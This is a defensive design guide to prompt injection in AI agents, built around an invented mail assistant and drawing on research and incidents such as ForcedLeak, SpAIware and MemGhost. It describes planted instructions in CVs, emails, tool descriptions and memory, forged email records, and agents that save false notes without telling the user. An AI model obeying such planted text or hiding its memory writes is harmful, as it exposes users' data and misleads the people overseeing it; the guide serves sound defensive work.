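# Prompt injection through external data: identifying high-risk boundaries and deciding whether to keep an AI feature

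## What prompt injection is and why it needs a boundary outside the model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which untrusted text in the model's input makes the system do something its user or developer did not ask for. That text may come from a web page, an email, a document or another program's reply, and the person who wrote it may never have used the system. The harm ranges from a slanted summary to stolen files, depending on what the surrounding software lets the model's output trigger. The attack was named in 2022 and still has no general cure, so a designer has to decide where to place limits that hold even when the model follows the wrong text.

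David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a tool for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software pastes each candidate's CV below that instruction. One candidate has added a line, hidden from human readers, that tells the model to skip the scoring and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the candidate's data as an instruction.

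Most systems now do more than score documents. An invented example is a mail assistant for one office worker. It summarises the inbox, searches the web, remembers the user's preferences and sends replies from the user's own address. It is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and uses tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching, reading a file or sending a message. The context is everything available to the model at one step: instructions, conversation, retrieved material and tool results. A session is a run that shares one context, and a new session starts with a fresh one. Memory is anything the system itself writes down and reads again in a later session. Here it is a file of notes on the user's tone, contacts and habits. As first proposed, the assistant can open every message in the mailbox and sends replies without asking.

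### How instructions and outside text come to share one context

Suppose the user asks for a summary of last night's email. The software starts a text with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, then adds notes from memory, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model first outputs a call to the tool that reads email. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the emails to the text. The model then generates its next output from the entire text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

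By that point the context contains untrusted content, meaning any text, image or data that someone outside the user's and developer's control could have written or altered. The inbox is an entry point, a place where such content can get in. Nothing in the cycle keeps the stranger's sentences apart from the developer's. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments on which a model operates. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, likewise attributes many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

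Developers use markers to show where the system prompt, the user's turn or a tool's result begins and ends. Model makers train their models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models preserve these distinctions internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four models, the classifier still gave user text a probability of 76 to 88 percent and tool text no more than 20 percent. If the labels had determined how the models represented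 the messages, it would have classified them as tool text.

Wording therefore mattered more than the label. The same measurement also tracked the success of attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate was 2 percent where the planted command registered least as user text and 70 percent where it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. A model can also refuse a planted command because the command resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that most present resistance is of this kind, which would make it weakest against phrasings nobody has yet tried.

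### The name, and what it covers

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained a contrary command, even if the prompt warned it about such tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that it mattered because developers were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and members of the public soon got it to disclose its instructions and issue threats.

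Those attackers all addressed the system themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never talks to the system plants text in material it will read. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on that page that the user could not see was enough to steer it. The paper also pointed out that an attacker can target mail software by sending it an email, and that an assistant able to both read and send messages could pass the planted text on to other people's inboxes. It compared letting a model process retrieved text to running code from an unknown source.

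NIST separates direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and writes the queries. For example, a user of the mail assistant might get it to print the developer's confidential instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the system will take in while it runs. The user is the victim when, for example, a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a contract.

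Jailbreaking, which is often confused with prompt injection, means persuading a model to ignore the safety restrictions its maker trained into it, for instance to get instructions for making a drug. Willison's test, recorded on the blog maxime.sh in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separates most cases by saying that an attack is not prompt injection unless an application has combined trusted and untrusted text. Usage varies, however. NIST classes jailbreaking as a direct attack, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reserves "prompt injection" for cases where a third party misleads the model, which excludes the cases that gave rise to the name. The distinction matters in practice because, as Willison observes, developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to ignore it. They think a model that recites something forbidden embarrasses its vendor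 and doesn't concern them.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written program pastes a visitor's entry, such as a surname, directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database receives a single string and runs the fragment as part of the command, which may give the visitor the entire customer table.

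Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database treats the surname only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields, and that text in the data field could still override the instructions. By April 2023 he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

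David C, writing for the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never be fully cured in the way SQL injection was. A database executes instructions and stores or uses data, and parameterised queries work because they enforce that existing difference. The same is true of fixes for other classic flaws, such as those that stop a processor from running the contents of memory meant for data. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it processes the developer's orders and the candidate's CV in the same way, by predicting the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking the data, and scanning for attacks are therefore all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. They may lower the odds of a successful attack, but they cannot give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

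The conclusion needs its "may" because the fact that a model predicts tokens does not by itself prove that no future design could keep two channels apart. Ye and colleagues treat building such a design as an open research question. The argument also doesn't show that training is futile. OpenAI likens prompt injection to phishing and trains its models to recognise attempts, much as a company trains its staff. But a sensible company also limits what one clerk can pay out alone, in case one is fooled anyway. OpenAI calls prompt injection a "frontier, challenging research problem", and a developer who ships a product this year has to build with models as they are.

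### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with an old fault in operating systems called the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for others while holding powers of its own. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, so that it could record statistics about its use there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

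The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and itself, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people might have had good reason to write there. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. The customer supplies another for his own output, but he cannot supply one for the billing records because he does not have it.

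The mail assistant is also a deputy, because it acts with the user's authority over the mailbox while reading text from people who have no such authority. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail, and one of the messages leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The mail server would receive a valid request from the user's account, just as Tymshare's operating system found a valid licence.

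Hardy's colleagues could rewrite the compiler so that every request to write carried the right authority. But a language model can't be fixed this way, because it computes its request to send a message from the entire context, and no one can reliably tell whether the request came from the user's sentence or the stranger's. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system does. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

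### A boundary around the model

Security engineers call the line where such safeguards belong a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes it as separating areas of a system that have different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. The receiving side may need to treat data that crosses the boundary as untrusted and either validate or block it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* cites a stricter concept from Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, the security boundary, which is a wall that code and data cannot pass "without the authorization of a security policy".

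The blog also recalls that Microsoft had meant User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program gains administrator rights, to be a boundary. Microsoft's own engineers showed before release that they could not defend it as one, so the company dropped the claim but kept the feature, which still did some good. Similarly, a system prompt that tells the model to ignore commands in emails and markers around tool results are both worth having, but neither should be treated as a boundary.

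A boundary can't be built inside the context because text from every source feeds the same computation. The least trusted text in the context therefore sets the level of trust for the output. Once a mail assistant has opened a stranger's message, a request from the model to send a file merits no more confidence than the same request from the stranger. That leaves two places for a boundary. Software can control which material enters the context before the model reads it, and it can decide whether to carry out what the model then requests. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components in its discussion of deliberately corrupted models, but the advice applies equally well to a sound model that has just read a hostile email.

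A limit of this kind is an independent control. Ordinary software or a separate decision-maker enforces it, so an attacker cannot remove it by persuading the model. For example, a mail server could refuse to send attachments to addresses the user has never written to. This rule applies however persuasive a stranger's email is, and the server does not have to recognise the email as an attack.

A high-risk boundary is a point where untrusted content can pass into a prompt, memory or an action and lead to serious harm unless a separate control stops it. In the mail assistant as first proposed, a stranger's message can cause the assistant to send a reply in the user's name, with anything in the mailbox attached, and the model is the only safeguard. Some crossings need less protection. If text in a newsletter skews the assistant's summary of it, for example, the user loses little.

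## List the places where outside text enters the prompt

Before designers can decide which entry points need protection, they have to account for everything that reaches the model's context. It is better to run a typical task, log the complete text the software sends to the model at each step, and trace every piece back to its source than to rely on a design document, which lists only the sources somebody planned. The logs often contain text nobody thought of as input, such as file names, error messages and tool descriptions. One run covers only the sources that task used, so designers should also search the code for sources that other tasks could use.

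### Judge each item by its authors

For every item on the list, the designer asks who can write to it, who can alter it later, and whether anyone reviews it before it reaches the model. If anyone outside the user's and developer's control can write to the item or alter it, it is untrusted content. A review can make an attack less likely, but it is enough only if the reviewer sees exactly what the model will receive and nobody can change it afterwards. For example, a recruiter who looked over the CV in the NCSC's example would have missed the hidden line.

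Text that came from outside the company is still outside text when it is stored in an internal system. Much of the text in a customer database, for example, is what customers told the company, including names, complaints, order notes and support tickets. Staff tend to think of these records as internal because they sit behind the company's login, but the login only controls who can open them. Notes that an employee types up from a phone call also count as outside text, because they record the caller's words.

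Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), an account of a white paper by the security company Noma, describes an attack of this kind called ForcedLeak. The attacker planted text in a public web form that creates sales leads in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. When an employee later asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, to process the lead, the agent read only data from the company's own system, but that data included the planted text. The agent followed the text, looked up sensitive records and leaked them through the address of an image.

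### Web pages and search results

A website's owner can change a page between visits, and other people may add comments, reviews or job adverts to it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often web pages already contain text meant to redirect a language model. Their software searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Two reviewers, helped by automatic grouping, then separated real attempts from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

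The crawl contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, and those pages were on only 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The true number is higher, because a search for known phrases misses new wordings, most other languages and text that a site shows only to AI agents. The crawl also underrepresents social media and pages behind a login. Site operators had placed 81 percent of the injections in the crawl. Another 18 percent were in material such as job postings, and only 2 percent were in comments and similar visitor content, so avoiding sites with comment sections would have excluded very few.

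Most of the injections were crude. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the collection, and nearly all told the model to drop its task and do something else. The commonest aim, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt the AI system processing the page, usually by making it output nonsense. Some site owners had defensive aims. In 4,093 cases they tried to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and in 3,096 they tried to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 injections promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 sought to extract secrets or a system prompt. (Some injections had several aims and count more than once.)

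About 70 percent of the injections were in places a browser never displays, such as page metadata, comments in the source code and the headers a server sends ahead of a page. People who put injections in ordinary page elements often hid them with tiny type, matching colours or overlapping objects. Whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the software prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of these injections, with the pages around them, in four formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of trials when software had stripped the page to plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received the full HTML, the code that describes a page's structure and appearance. Stripping a page removes the signs that somebody had hidden a passage. However, the HTML figure makes the models look more resistant than they are, because some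 couldn't handle the longer input and a fifth of those trials ended in errors. The test also covered only summaries, so it gives no rate for agents with tools.

Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It also found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and pages that try to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these to be relatively unsophisticated. Detections in the malicious category rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise may have started from a very small base.

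Some text addressed to AI systems is well meant. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, put a directive at the top of its article on web-based attacks asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it. A system that complies is still following instructions from an outside source.

All these findings concern text on public web pages. An attacker targeting a particular company could email its staff, and no web crawl would record the message. A low rate of prompt injection on the web therefore doesn't show that the risk from email is low.

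Search results and product listings need their own entry in the inventory because an agent can take in a title or description without opening the page behind it. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a seller who controlled only its own product's text. An assistant running on GPT-5 compared three options and could recommend one, while other language models played the users. The planted text told the assistant to favour the seller's product, relate it to what it knew about the user, and offer help with next steps. Across three test environments, approvals of the product rose by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points. The seller never saw the user's private information, and the products' factual records did not change. Real people may be harder to sway than the simulated users.

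### Email, invitations and files

Anyone who has a person's email address can put text in that person's inbox. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack on an office assistant may not need direct input from the user. For example, if a mail assistant summarized the inbox every morning, a stranger's message would enter the prompt before the user typed anything.

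A calendar invitation also contains outside text, since the organiser writes its title, location and description. Some calendars add the event before the recipient accepts it, and the organiser can change the description later. An assistant that checks the user's free time may therefore read text from someone whose email the user never opened.

People usually upload documents to get help with something another person wrote, such as a contract, an invoice or a CV, but designers often record the uploader as the author. Files also have parts that don't appear on the printed page, including document properties, reviewers' comments, speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet columns. Many models can read words in pictures, so a screenshot or a scanned letter belongs in the inventory too.

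### Shared documents, retrieval indexes and code

Anyone who can edit a shared document may have written some of its text, including guests from other companies and anyone with an open editing link. The same is true of documents in a retrieval index, which many companies use to let a model answer questions from their own files. Software typically splits the documents into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. When a user asks a question, the software computes a list for the question too, then adds the passages with the closest numbers to the model's context.

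To poison such an index, an attacker needs to get one passage into it, worded to resemble a question people are likely to ask. The software will then fetch the passage for people who ask that question, and they may never see which document it came from. Help Net Security also describes a case called ContextCrush, in which a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor for help and Cursor looked up documentation in a poisoned entry of a library called Context7. The planted text led Cursor to read files on the developer's machine and post their contents on a page the attacker controlled, while the developer saw only ordinary coding help. An inventory should therefore list every feed into an index, who can write to each feed, and how soon the index drops a passage after someone corrects or deletes the original.

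Code repositories also mix text from different authors. In a public project, strangers can report problems, comment on them and propose changes to the code. An attacker used a proposed change to hijack Amazon's coding assistant Q, with instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. In the DockerDash attack, the instructions were in a software package's metadata. When Docker's assistant inspected the package, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

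### Tool results, tool descriptions and skills

When a tool returns data, the text comes from whoever wrote that data, regardless of who made the tool. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes a 2025 demonstration against Cursor that began with a message on Slack, the workplace chat service. Cursor read the message through a Slack connection the user had approved, and the text led Cursor to add a server chosen by the attacker to its own configuration. The connection worked as intended, but the user's approval of it didn't guarantee that the messages it delivered were safe.

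That connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a host is the application that uses them, such as the mail assistant. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how a server is connected to a host. Someone finds the server in a public registry and adds it to the host's configuration. The host then fetches each tool's name, parameters and description and includes them in the context. A tool's description therefore enters the context even if the model never calls the tool.

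Tool poisoning means planting instructions in such a description or another part of a tool's definition. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* assembled 114 malicious servers and found that the same attack takes different forms in a tool's description, in the definition of the inputs it accepts and in its replies. A reviewer has to check all of these and make sure they don't change later. According to Help Net Security, a host set to use the latest version of a server downloads any new release each time the agent loads, so the publisher can replace a harmless description with a poisoned one after the customer has approved it.

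Agent skills are files of instructions that the software loads directly into the context to teach the model a procedure, such as how to format a company's invoices. They are usually static, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace them later. But because skills consist of instructions, a reviewer cannot reject one merely for containing commands.

Ox Security, which sells software-security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 percent of the MCP servers and 26 percent of the skills it had flagged. Code that runs on installation, a common warning sign in ordinary software, appeared in 16 percent of the flagged servers but none of the flagged skills, so a scanner that checked only for that sign would have passed all of those skills.

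The 22 percent covers only flagged servers, so it doesn't show what share of all MCP servers contain an attack. It also comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem. Island, another vendor, used a wider base and found signs of instruction or output manipulation in about 3.3 percent of server builds. The two companies counted different things, and a suspicious sign doesn't prove an attack. Snyk, also a security vendor, scanned 3,984 skills from the public catalogue ClawHub and reported critical security issues in 534. It counts fetching web pages or social media posts as a risk in itself, since even an honest author's skill can bring in other people's text.

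For many MCP servers, a designer applying the authorship test cannot be sure who can write the description or alter it later, and should treat it as untrusted. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of packages on npm, a large catalogue of JavaScript code. It also found that 67 percent of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot verify the code. In a separate survey of 15,465 public servers, Ox found no vetting by marketplaces and came across expired domains (The Hacker News, *Welcome to the Jungle*, 2026). Anyone who registers an expired domain may be able to answer in the original publisher's place.

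### Messages from other agents

Some systems divide work among several agents, which send each other requests and results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes how a single compromised agent can spread an attack because the others trust its messages. To apply the authorship test here, the designer has to consider who could have written anything in the sending agent's context. If a research agent summarizes a web page for the mail assistant, the page's owner is a possible author of that summary. Summarizing the page may remove a planted command, but it isn't guaranteed to.

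### False data without a command

The attacks described so far mostly rely on text that the model follows as an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an outsider can misdirect an agent without giving it an instruction. Software usually passes an email to the model as a record with labelled fields, such as sender, subject and body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that imitates this layout, so the model treats part of it as a second email from someone the user trusts. If the user has asked the assistant to send a file to the address a colleague supplied, the assistant takes the address from the fake email and sends the file to the attacker.

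This attack forges the source of the text, whereas the model can still attribute an ordinary lie in an email to the person who sent it. SQL injection requires the exact punctuation the database recognises, so a program can neutralise those characters. A language model also responds to text that only resembles the expected punctuation. Attacks still worked after the software had marked the punctuation as plain text, and even when the attackers used the wrong characters.

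Choi and colleagues tried the technique on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using records such as emails, calendar events and comments on code. The models returned the attacker's false data in 31 to 43 percent of attempts. With simplified descriptions of web pages, the range was 33 to 100 percent. The attacks also worked on real products. A crafted product review could make three browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a purchase button when they were supposed to be collecting reviews. Three coding agents ran a stranger's command because a comment appeared to come from the project's maintainer. They asked the user for approval first, but their explanation repeated the false attribution.

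In a simulated office where GPT-5.2 worked with email, files and banking, 0.2 percent of 935 conventional attacks, which planted a command, succeeded, compared with 49 percent of 108 attacks that used false data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens input for planted commands, detected 326 of the conventional attacks and none of the false-data attacks. AlignmentCheck, a filter that compares an agent's action with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks because the agent was doing what the user had asked, but with the wrong data. A clean result from a filter that looks for commands is therefore no evidence that an email's apparent sender or contents are genuine.

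Adding random characters to the field names, so that an outsider could not predict them, cut the attack success rate to 29 percent and hardly affected ordinary work. Only a strict system that labels data with its origin and restricts its use stopped all 108 attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 percent to 36.5 percent.

The inventory should therefore list the author of each field. In an email, the mail service assigns the message identifier and records the sending address, while the sender writes the subject and body. The sender also chooses the display name beside the address, which can be any name.

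### The mail assistant's inventory

The table applies the test to the mail assistant. In this example, the developer wrote the mail tool and connects to an outside company's search tool through MCP.

| Item in the context | Who can write it | Who can alter it later | Who reviews it first | Untrusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and mail tool description | The developer | The developer | The developer's colleagues | No |
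| User's request | The user | Nobody | Nobody | Only text pasted from elsewhere |
| Email subject, body and sender's display name | Anyone with the address | Nobody after delivery | A spam filter, for other purposes | Yes |
| Quoted earlier messages | The latest sender, who can edit the quotation | Nobody after delivery | Nobody | Yes |
| Attachments, including images and metadata | The file's creator and anyone who handled it | Nobody after delivery | A virus scanner, for other purposes | Yes |
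| Calendar invitations | The organiser | The organiser | Nobody | Yes |
| Search result titles and extracts | Website owners | Website owners | Nobody | Yes |
| Web pages | Owners, commenters and advertisers | The same people | Nobody | Yes |
| Search tool description | The search company | The search company, with any update | The developer, at installation only | Yes |
| Notes from memory | The assistant, drawing on anything in its context | The assistant | Nobody | Yes, until the designer can trace their sources |

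Such lists often omit attachments, file metadata and quoted replies. Designers tend to write "email" and think only of the message body, although the software may also extract text from attachments. Metadata gets in when a program converts a file and includes its title, author and comments along with the text. A quoted reply arrives in the latest sender's message, so that person may have changed it, even if it looks like something the user wrote. If the assistant needs the user's earlier words, it can fetch them from the sent folder.

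Tool descriptions are easy to miss because they arrive with the software and developers think of them as documentation. The search company's description is in the mail assistant's context even when the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. The developer can keep out unreviewed changes by storing an approved copy and having ordinary software reject any description that differs from it.

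## Find what the system stores and reads again later

The mail assistant writes notes and reads them in later sessions, so an outsider who gets one false sentence into those notes can influence the assistant for weeks without sending another email. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

### How one reading becomes a lasting one

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, describes memory with two formulas. Before session t starts, the system retrieves stored material c that suits the user's request x: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ). When the session ends, the system updates its memory M from the session's record τ: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where U is whatever the product does to extract, link or merge notes. The record includes tool results, so one planted email can change Mₜ, and every later state of the memory builds on Mₜ.

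When the system writes a note, it usually leaves out the source. An email arrives with a sender and a date, but the note made from it may record only that the user prefers a certain supplier, as if the user had dictated it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents typically have no check between the model's decision to save something and the write itself. Later sessions treat the note as trusted knowledge. Anyone who investigates one of these sessions will find the user's request and the assistant's note, but not the original email.

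### Where to look for stored text

A designer can search for everything the agent is able to write, then check whether a later session loads it. The obvious example is saved facts about the user. An agent may save a fact because of an instruction in some text it read, or because of a system prompt instruction to keep whatever seems relevant. Dash and colleagues point out that a policy this vague lets in false facts that contain no command, since they look like useful information.

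Conversation summaries are easier to overlook. When the context is nearly full or a session ends, many agents summarize the conversation and store the result. The prompts for this step rarely include an instruction to separate the user's words from outside text. An attacker can repeat a claim so that it seems important, or send enough text to trigger the summary while the claim is still in the context.

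Task notes record past jobs and how they turned out. A false record of a successful job can lead the agent to follow a procedure it never carried out. Some agents also turn completed jobs into skills, which they revise after each use. If an attacker added a step to the original job, the agent may treat each error-free run as confirmation that the step belongs there.

Instruction files and settings deserve particular attention because they often load in every session. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its standing instructions, notes on the user and scheduled tasks in text files that the agent can edit. Coding agents have similar files, and in the Slack attack on Cursor the agent changed its own configuration. Several users or agents may also share a store. A retrieval index filled by other people raises the question of authorship covered earlier, but in a shared memory one user's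 conversation can become another user's context without anyone uploading a document.

### The ChatGPT cases

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could store false information and instructions in that memory. OpenAI closed his report as a safety issue rather than a security concern, according to an account quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024).

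Rehberger described a full attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Untrusted content planted an instruction in memory, and from then on the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered, even in new chats. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that blocked the route used to send the data out, but untrusted content could still write to memory (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026). A planted memory can also do harm without sending data to an attacker. In another of Rehberger's demonstrations, a false memory made ChatGPT refuse every later request.

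As a stronger precaution, ChatGPT passed web browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers at the security company Tenable got around this. They got SearchGPT to include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them, which let the researchers plant and extract memories. Tenable first asked for a security contact in December 2024, and its advisory lists no fix.

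### How often controlled attacks succeed

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of agents much like the mail assistant. The attacker could send one email, had no access to the agent's memory and got no feedback. The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails, using their own imitation of a personal agent as the target. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false note, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the note changed the agent's behaviour in a new session. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on 56 cases that were not part of MemGhost's training.

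| Agent and model | Scheduled check, user away | User asks for a summary | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 19.6 |

Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a test that used only those would have made both agents look safe. The last column shows how much the attack depends on the agent not telling the user what it did. When the user asked OpenClaw to report its actions, it usually revealed what it had done, but it still saved the false note in 67.9 percent of cases. The user would have had to notice this in the report and delete the note.

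The study's design probably raised the rates. Each trial began with a clean workspace, so few genuine notes could contradict the false one. Zhang and colleagues had also discarded 92 of 200 candidate cases because the false note didn't change the agent's behaviour even when they inserted it directly. The study's emails went straight to a test inbox without passing through a spam filter. Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had also sent its emails through ordinary Gmail accounts, and that more than half the cases still ended with a false note in memory. The published paper doesn't include that result.

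OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection unless it also crosses a boundary, such as an approval step or a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted area. MemGhost crosses none because the agent is already allowed to write its own notes. OpenClaw objected that the study ignored its advice to give untrusted email to a separate reader agent that has no memory, file or shell tools and passes on only a summary. That criticism is fair, and such a reader could not write notes. But Tenable's attack on ChatGPT shows that instructions can survive in the text one model passes to another, so the main agent would still need a limit on what it saves. OpenClaw said it was considering source records, logs and confirmation prompts.

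Models vary widely in how well they resist saving false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories, using a reusable attack text refined by an automated search. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave the assistant. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories that concerned actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack, from the document to changed behaviour in a later conversation, succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of the conversational tests.

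Genuine entries already in memory can make a poisoning attack much less effective. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patients from a shared memory. The attackers were ordinary users who could question the agent but not edit its memory directly. With an empty memory, the attack made GPT-4o-mini use the wrong patient's data about 62 percent of the time. With six genuine entries already stored, two of them about the patient concerned, the rate fell to 6.67 percent. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53 percent to zero. The test used older models and a single pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

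The same fall may not occur with the mail assistant. The hospital agent retrieved only the three stored entries most similar to a question, and with GPT-4o-mini genuine entries often filled those places. If the mail assistant loads its whole file of notes in every session, any false note in the file is always included. Genuine notes might still lead the model to the right answer, as Sunil and colleagues suggest happened with Llama, but only if the file already covers the same subject.

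### Controls on writing and reading

The most reliable control is to stop automatic writes once untrusted content has entered the context. Ordinary software can disable the memory tool for the rest of the session and exclude the session's record from any later summary, which matters when a separate program extracts memories after the conversation. But the mail assistant reads email in nearly every session, so it would learn almost nothing by itself, and the user would have to enter preferences on a settings page.

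Under a looser rule, the assistant can propose a note, but the user decides whether to save it. Software should show the exact text and its source outside the chat, because the model's account of its actions may leave out the saved note. A "yes" typed in the chat isn't enough. Dash and colleagues describe planted text that waits for the user to agree to something else, then uses that answer as the signal to save a note. A user who gets ten proposals a day will probably start approving them unread, so it makes sense to ask only about notes that affect recipients, payments or permissions, and to discard other proposals that come from outside text.

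Notes also need a source label that survives summarising. If the label is only part of the note's text, the model can drop it the next time it condenses the file, so software should store the label separately and copy it to everything derived from the note. *MemLineage* (2026) tracks the origins of notes this way and aims to block sensitive actions that rely on untrusted memory, while keeping the notes available for other uses. However, labels spread quickly. A summary of a day's work inherits the label of every email the assistant read that day, and those labels apply even to sentences that came from the user.

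Automatic screening can discard many genuine records and still miss attacks. *MAFIA* (2026) tested A-MemGuard, which looks for conflicts among retrieved records, on hospital data. In the first three of nine test pairs, it flagged 73 to 76 percent of poisoned records from one attack, but also 41 to 48 percent of genuine records. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a filter that inspected incoming email missed 92 percent of the MemGhost messages. Sunil and colleagues found that a poorly set trust threshold could either reject every entry or let subtle attacks through.

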